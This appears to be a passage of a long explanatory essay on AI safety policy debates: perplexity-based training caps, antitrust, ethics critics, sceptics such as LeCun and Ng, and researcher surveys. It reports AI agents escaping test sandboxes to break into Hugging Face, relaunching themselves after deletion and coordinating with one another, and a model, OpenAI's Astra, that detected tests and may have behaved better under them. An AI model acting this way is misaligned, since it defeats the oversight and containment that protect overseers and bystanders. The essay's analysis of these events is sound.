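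Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to train past a certain score until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a method to succeed chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning. If the first limit were 0.70, for example, companies would stop there until researchers had such a method, then set the next limit. Pachocki set no actual first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

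Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what developers add later by teaching the model to reason. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although almost three years separated them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

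Companies also use different test texts and divide words into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. They could agree on a shared test, but someone would have to ensure no company trained on it, and embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates. Perplexity may still be a better basis for a cap than computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and a cap on computing power wouldn't limit those gains.

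### What stands in the way

Companies mention American antitrust law more than any other obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable agreements between competitors, and courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever the motive. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against its harms. Holland & Knight therefore think a promise to slow down together is far riskier than joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

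Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei has called for a narrower waiver. Officials doubt that companies need either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. These assurances mostly concern cooperation on safety, such as sharing information about threats. They don't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI, so the companies' worry is reasonable. But Irving is right that antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down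 by itself.

Any agreement with China faces problems of verification as well as trust. Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to his comparison between a speed limit on AI's self-improvement and the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy, so he is asking Beijing to cooperate with a plan designed partly to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

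President Trump rejected the slowdown within days, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, but that none of it is legally enforceable. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity would serve that purpose.

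### Telling a strategy from a rationalisation

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of these companies have persuaded themselves that they are the good guys. This is hard to test by listening to them, because a leader who was right about the strategy would say much the same things as one who had rationalised it.

AI companies have incentives to rationalise staying at the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei answers that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and asks for laws that would bind Anthropic too. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such laws would burden newcomers more than rich incumbents. Anthropic's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of whether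 it is rationalising, and a commitment that required it to give something up would be stronger.

One such commitment would be to say in advance what would make the company stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. As thezvi points out, he doesn't explain how the company would find that out. The promise would be much more credible if the company published a list of test results that would halt training and left evaluators free to report them.

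Alexander suggests that a company should state formally that it would join a slowdown if all its competitors did, even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit. It could also pay a team to work out the details of an agreement and ways to verify it, and take seriously a "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success and start helping it. Protesters have marched on company headquarters to demand the formal statement, although several chief executives have already hinted at something similar. Amodei would have to clarify his position. He calls a pause infeasible and also undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits, so it is unclear whether he would want one even if China joined.

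A company could also accept some delay on its own, as Anthropic did in November when it postponed a training run. How much delay is enough is a matter of judgement, and a company that believes the replacement argument will keep the delay short. But it shouldn't use that argument to justify lowering its safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 rule counts against OpenAI here, because it lets the least careful competitor influence how careful the company will be.

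## The case for putting present harms first

Many AI ethics researchers think that the argument over how fast to build more powerful AI leaves out most of what matters. They think AI is already hurting people, mostly those with little say in how it works. They argue that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from these people, and that it flatters AI companies by making their products sound almost godlike. There is good evidence that the harm is unequal, but it is much harder to show that talk of extinction distracts people from it, and the best experiments so far have found little sign that it does.

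### The reply to the pause letter

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the classic statement of this view. They had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. According to TIME, the paper blamed the models' biases on developers' choice to put speed before safety. Gebru left Google in the dispute over the paper.

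The pause letter of March 2023 cited the paper, whose authors objected. Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". DAIR (2023), the independent research institute Gebru had founded, published a joint reply on 31 March.

The authors thought the letter ignored three harms. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few. Synthetic text and images spread prejudice and make information less trustworthy. A handful of people are gaining more and more power. The authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media. But they blamed its talk of "powerful digital minds" on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future. They said such language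 hides the responsibility of the people who build the systems.

They wanted laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold them responsible for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the models' output. They did not want to leave these decisions to academics, because many of them depend on Silicon Valley's money.

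The demand for disclosure is at least as relevant now, since the leading companies reveal little about how they train their models. The description of powerful AI as imaginary is harder to defend now, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. If a few companies own the systems, more capable systems will give them more power.

### Who controls the technology and who pays for it

The four authors denied that the race to build larger models is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". On this view, someone who asks how much progress we should give up for safety has already accepted the companies' idea of progress. The better questions are who chose this technology, who profits from it and who is harmed by it.

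*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists some well-documented harms. Commercial face analysis made more errors on some combinations of race and gender than on others. Language models made racist judgements about people based on their dialect. A health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. A six-month pause on training larger models would not have helped those patients, who needed someone to check the algorithm and a way to challenge its decisions.

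Work is another example. In *Taking on the AI Con*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, about their book on AI hype. Hanna expects AI to make jobs worse more often than it eliminates them, for instance when a company lays off its staff and hires them back as gig workers. Bender therefore considers laws protecting the right to organise an important kind of AI regulation. The best-known example Hanna gives is the Writers Guild of America, which struck for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms on generative AI.

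Gebru wants a different kind of progress. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she argued that research money should stop coming from corporations and the military, and praised Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving languages on its own modest computing cluster. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she also objects to treating AI mainly as a national security issue, because this can take decisions about it out of public debate.

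These researchers are right that "progress" can mean different things, and that a society can choose among them. But changing who controls AI would not remove the tradeoff between speed and safety. For example, a public laboratory with a very capable model would still have to decide whether to release it before testing was finished.

### Fear as marketing

In 2026 Gebru also accused the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* that Musk, Altman and Amodei market faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that people who promote AI and people who fear it both proclaim its awesome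 power, and that journalists tend to believe insiders of both kinds and treat outside critics as mere sceptics.

The unenforceable White House accord of September 2026 fits Gebru's description. But fear of extinction has also led to proposals the companies would hate, such as the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which would be unlikely if that fear were a marketing campaign.

Sanders's record is also relevant to the distraction argument. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised a panel he had held on AI's existential threat, and Hanna complained that he mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. Yet their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, had been impressed by his press conference with union leaders a few weeks earlier, which was almost entirely about workers. His fear of extinction evidently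 hadn't made him forget them, though he may have given them less time than he otherwise would.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction argument is that attention, money and researchers' time are limited, so whatever goes to extinction risk may be taken from work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe the feared result as "deferred justice", in which fair treatment has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

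In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of the argument about public attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

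Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes in the first and third experiments. In the second and third, they rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower the ratings of present harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points.

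The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

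The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them, as does a student who can write only one thesis. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

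AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that fear of powerful AI attracts money, but not that it takes money from ethics research, because a donor who worries mainly about extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar gap in the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and the investment made people worry. The paper finds more merit in the complaint about executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves, since their doing so could well distract from current harms.

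### What the two fields publish

Conference papers give some idea of how researchers spend their time. Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to sort them by main focus. A second version of the model then went through the papers sorted into safety or ethics, removed those in which it was only a minor topic, and coded the methods, evidence and harms in the rest. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. To check the labels, the researchers had a model from another family recode samples. Where the labels differed, one of the researchers decided, and agreed with the original label 73% of the time.

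Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. It overtook ethics that year, but ethics had also grown, from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share stayed between 5% and 7%. From these numbers, ethics doesn't appear to have lost its researchers to safety, though it might have grown faster without the competition.

The two kinds of paper appear in different places. Conferences on machine learning and language processing accepted 97.1% of the safety papers, and the three ethics conferences only 63 papers. About two thirds of ethics papers also appear at the technical conferences. Silva and Oduro found a larger difference in the methods and evidence:

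| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro interpret this using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he were all of humanity. They infer that the safety field decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Similarly, most frontier companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination.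 Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.

The definitions partly explain why 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people and only 11% of safety papers do. Silva and Oduro count bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem for frontier models, and they don't count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. The figure of three in 254 is more reliable, because it depends on the wording of the abstracts and not on which field the model assigned them to. The near absence of studies of people is also a fair criticism. Safety researchers can't study the users of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, but they could study the people who use today's chatbots.

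Most of the safety papers study how current models work and fail, rather than extinction. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that probe for weaknesses, and alignment training make up 72% of them. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. More of that work probably appears in preprints and company reports, which the study left out. But at the conferences, ethics researchers compete for space mainly with people who study current models.

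### Common ground

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the two agendas share enough methods and aims to belong together. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, found in a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail in ordinary use. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, a category that included the few papers on existential risk. They therefore regard AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that protects aircraft passengers and patients. They don't want researchers to abandon existential risk, but they worry that defining the field by it puts off people who care about safety for other reasons, and makes those who doubt the extinction arguments resist safety measures in general.

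The same tools can often be used to address both present harms and existential risks. A method that reveals why a model gave an answer could help one researcher catch a model deceiving its overseers and another find out why a bank's software refused a loan. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can also worsen existential risks. For example, if people no longer trusted any video, it would be harder to warn them about a pandemic.

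How much the fields overlap depends heavily on what counts as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for the word "robust", which brings in much ordinary reliability research. Silva and Oduro put most such work in a separate class. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model gave only 27% the same label.

Shared tools can also have unequal effects. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that filters for toxic language, which developers use to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem, but it is also a defect in a safety measure. Safety teams would be more likely to notice such defects if they worked with the people who study them. But Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics research.

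People who fear extinction have a practical reason to take present harms seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. The pause letter and DAIR's reply both called for watermarks and for developers to be held responsible for the harm they cause. A campaigner could probably win more support for those measures by talking about jobs than about extinction.

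## The case that the danger is overstated

Many practitioners think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though their reasons are not all consistent with each other. Some trust engineers to fix AI's faults as they appear. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to keep up. The accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, think delay would do more harm than AI will.

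### Faults that engineers can fix

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who now runs the start-up AMI Labs, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked of them. He said they got out of the closed environments in which developers test software because "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed".

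Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, made the same argument at more length in The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026). He thinks the biggest change in AI risk is in hacking, where agents tirelessly try one tactic after another, but he says their attempts take time and defenders may detect them. He adds that open models without guardrails are already easy to get, so far without catastrophe. He thinks the bottleneck for biological weapons is lab work and manufacturing, not intelligence. Ng concedes that today's agents are unpredictable, but sees no reason why sound engineering can't make them extremely safe. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said in October that engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that "we are now in the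 middle of that process with AI".

This case assumes that current methods can't produce a system able to overpower people and that serious faults will show up while there is still time to fix them.

Much of the premise about current methods is out of date. TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* reports LeCun saying that AI tools are still not very good at reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with models that produce groundbreaking mathematics. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October he described current AI as reproducing knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions, because agents need software skills to break into computers and AI companies need them to build the next model.

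LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. He thinks robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that understands its surroundings and predicts what happens next. But he founded AMI Labs to build such systems. If it succeeds, he will have to rely on his other argument, that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no system could suddenly take over.

The premise about fixable faults fits the Hugging Face incident quite well. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French institute Inria, blamed "bad engineering practices" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

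The next fault may not be as easy to fix. Ng compares AI to a hammer, which nobody blames for a dent in the wall. The comparison is a sensible guide to who should pay for the damage, but it doesn't describe AI very well. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an edition of Ng's own newsletter, reports that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted beyond their developers' intent. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face built programs that relaunched themselves when deleted. Ng also played down the number of agents, 1,200, by saying that his laptop was running about 1,300 processes, but processes on a laptop don't recruit one another for a break-in. Clark (2026), in *Why Hugging Face worries me*, found the agents' communication and selflessness the scariest part of the incident.

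The best reply to the aviation comparison is that investigators can learn from a plane crash, while an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to investigate it. Aviation's method works if faults cause small accidents before large ones and if testers can detect the faults. OpenAI's Astra could often detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in tests than it would in ordinary use, a problem that doesn't arise when engineers test a wing. Aviation authorities also keep a new type of aircraft on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe, which is close to what supporters of pacing want.

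### A technology like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could change the world, but they call it a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), separates inventing new methods from building products and from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use them. Their argument depends on the premise that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which stays slow however fast laboratories develop new methods.

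History gives this some support. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. After a failure like this, institutions are wary of rushing to adopt the next tool.

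In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 conversation with Mounk, Narayanan still expected the transformation to come "over a period of decades, not months or years." His main example was software engineering. The 2025 essay had judged AI's effect on real-world software work to be modest. That judgment is out of date, because AI now writes most of the code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing. Narayanan's explanation is that writing code is only about a third of the job, and the other parts have expanded to fill the time AI saves. Another third is deciding what to build, and the rest is checking, delivering and taking responsibility for the result. Mounk asked why AI wouldn't take over those parts too in the next three, five or ten years, and the employment figures so far can't settle that question.

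But AI can be dangerous before it is widely adopted. *Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) cites the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch, who observes that an AI system must be reliable nearly all the time, across many kinds of task, to replace workers, but may need only a one-in-two chance of succeeding at a hacking task to be dangerous. A program that breaks into half of the companies it attacks is a serious threat, even though the same success rate would make it useless for processing invoices. Hacking also doesn't require anyone to redesign a factory first.

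The Hugging Face incident was also direct evidence against the premise about deployment, because the agents escaped during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

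They think their wider view has held up, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is fair, but later agents may hide their behaviour better.

Other critics object to the comparison with older technologies. The blog post *ai is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Narayanan and Kapoor intended their argument to hold however fast AI methods improve. It probably does for jobs and productivity, but it doesn't for cyberattacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor now call for urgent action on those.

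Their remedies are now fairly close to those of the people they criticise. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and more investment in control rather than alignment. They see standards for how companies are run as a key way to "pace the frontier". They still oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. The EU's AI Act already puts ordinary and exotic risks side by side. A single recital covers both cyberattacks and loss of control, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

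### The cost of waiting

Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged in September, "Run as fast as you can." Huang has a financial interest in faster progress because Nvidia sells AI chips, but Andrew Ng wrote much the same in The Batch that month: "Pausing AI progress will create much more harm than benefit."

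The deaths of people who miss a cure by a year are permanent, as is the extinction that supporters of a pause want to prevent. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives.

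If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger thinks, a delay would only have to remove less than a hundredth of it. Ng, by contrast, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance was about one in 10 million over a century, as Constantin reports. Removing that risk completely would save 800 lives on average, and no delay could be worth it. So the premise that does the work is that the risk is tiny, or that delay wouldn't reduce it. The cost of delay can't carry the argument alone. (The sum also leaves out future generations, who would make extinction look worse.)

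Ng argues that delay wouldn't help, because engineers have to discover problems by building things. In his view, a ten-year pause would postpone the safety fixes by about ten years too, while America's adversaries carried on. The best reply is Amodei's point that researchers still have a lot to learn from current models, though he is asking for only a year or two.

The accelerationists' case for speed is also weakened by some of their fellow sceptics' arguments. If hospitals take decades to absorb new technology, a one-year pause at the frontier would do patients little harm, because hospitals would still be adopting existing models. And if LeCun is right that, outside mathematics and software, AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, it won't cure many diseases soon.

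### Why they resist the word "tradeoff"

Many people in this camp dislike talk of a tradeoff between safety and progress because they regard reliability as part of making a product work. They would see an agent that escapes its sandbox as an unfinished product. Ng's example of an unsafe hammer is one whose head flies off in normal use, and fixing that wouldn't sacrifice progress in hammers. Huang also said that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one", and that companies can move quickly and pause when a system isn't safe, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

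The argument is strongest where the fault harms customers, since they can take their money elsewhere. It is weaker when the damage falls on a bystander during a test, as it did at Hugging Face. Careful testing also takes time, and OpenAI's executives were in a hurry. Aircraft designers routinely make a similar trade-off between weight and strength. Narayanan and Kapoor found that known control methods would have prevented the incident. This supports Ng's view that engineers can solve such problems, but it also means that a leading company didn't use an available solution.

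### The marketing charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had written in an essay that "we are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation convenient for the White House and some of Anthropic's rivals. He judged from his years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

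By late 2026, critics had made several versions of the charge that AI companies use talk of danger for their own benefit. Ng told the audience in New Delhi that frightening claims bring publicity, convince investors that the technology is powerful, and help persuade regulators to block free models that compete with expensive ones. He also thinks companies welcome an excuse when their agents do damage. The investor Steve Eisman thinks AI companies have realised that nothing protects them from competition and are manufacturing a crisis to get regulation. Jordan expects a listed company to use "we're saving humanity" as an excuse for missing its quarterly targets.

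These critics disagree about whether fear is good marketing. Ng called it "great PR", while LeCun told Forlini it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". LeCun also called Amodei "completely deluded", which suggests he thinks Amodei believes his own warnings rather than pretending to.

Ng suspects a well-orchestrated campaign. Wang (2026) alleges in a student newspaper investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, that effective altruists (members of a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk) used a network of political committees, charities and nonprofits to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. Constantin looked at the wave of posts after Coxon's resignation, some of them jokes by tech workers, and found imitation, not coordination. Both accounts could be partly right, but coordination is poor evidence of insincerity,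 because people also organise around things they sincerely believe.

### Telling sincere concern from strategy

One way to tell whether a warning about AI is sincere or marketing is to check whether the person gave it before they had anything to sell. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent the worry to advertise the company.

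In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi argues that if companies were using fear as marketing, they wouldn't discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and the most worried people wouldn't keep resigning to talk about it. Robert O'Callahan, for example, left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Jordan replies that people who resign attract attention and already have their stock options, so a resignation is better evidence if we know what the person gave up.

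Mint's *AI race* reports that Anthropic warned investors about existential dangers in its prospectus. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a prospectus companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Comparing the warning with what Anthropic tells governments would be more useful. In *Anthropic Is Going Public*, thezvi noticed that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric.

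Events in November are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single industry campaign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories. It came out the day before Anthropic's share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. Campaigners working for the company's benefit would have chosen another day. However, this is only weak evidence of what Anthropic's own executives believe.

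We would learn more from private messages and lobbying records. Executives who privately dismissed the danger while warning Congress about it would be guilty of roughly what Sacks alleged. So would a company that lobbied for licences only the richest developers could afford. If a company instead asked for strict rules on the largest developers and exemptions for small ones and free models, regulatory capture would be a poor explanation for its lobbying. The loss-of-control lawsuits that AI companies now face may make some of these documents public.

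A company can also be both sincere and self-interested. Prospect suggests that technology companies promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they came to believe it. A commercial motive wouldn't make the warnings false, and some of the people giving them have no model to sell. Jordan distrusts the executives because they are selling something, and he distrusts Hinton partly because Hinton has never built a company that offers real services to real people.

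## What surveys say practitioners believe

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect AI to do more good than harm, see a small but real chance of catastrophe, and want society to put more effort into safety research. They disagree about whether AI should advance faster or slower, and few name extinction as their greatest worry. The typical respondent doesn't fit neatly into any of the four camps. But the main surveys all ran before the Hugging Face incident, and the largest are more than two years old.

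### The chance of catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known survey, run by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group emailed about 20,000 people who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The 2,778 who took part were 15% of those whose email addresses worked.

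Nearly all of them gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question:

| Cause of the catastrophe | People who answered | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
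| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

These estimates are rough guesses. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined, yet people asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI catastrophe in general gave 5%. Adding a 100-year deadline to the general question should, if anything, lower the estimate, but the median stayed at 5%. Many respondents were probably picking a round number for something unlikely that they couldn't rule out, so we shouldn't read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

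In a fourth question, all respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

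Researchers who had thought a lot about the question put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the danger may have convinced them, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe.

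### What they want done about it

Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. About 70% wanted it to have more priority. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares this with 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. But nobody told the respondents what society would have to give up in return, and it's easier to favour more safety research when the question doesn't mention a trade-off.

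Another question came closer to the choice between safety and speed. Respondents said which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only about 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress, while 38% preferred faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry that slowing down would let careless rivals take the lead. Fewer than one in twenty chose "much slower", which would presumably include a halt, even though the survey came seven months after the pause letter. But the results are also awkward for accelerationists, since more than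 60% of respondents didn't want AI to go any faster.

The answers on alignment are also mixed. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

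This is less contradictory than it looks. A researcher might have thought in 2023 that alignment could wait until there were stronger models to study, which was Amodei's view at the time, or that it was too hard for extra effort to achieve much. So the 70% figure doesn't measure support for alignment research in particular. The definition of safety research that respondents saw also covered policy research and work on making models easier to interpret, and half of them saw a version that mentioned bias.

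### The greatest worry

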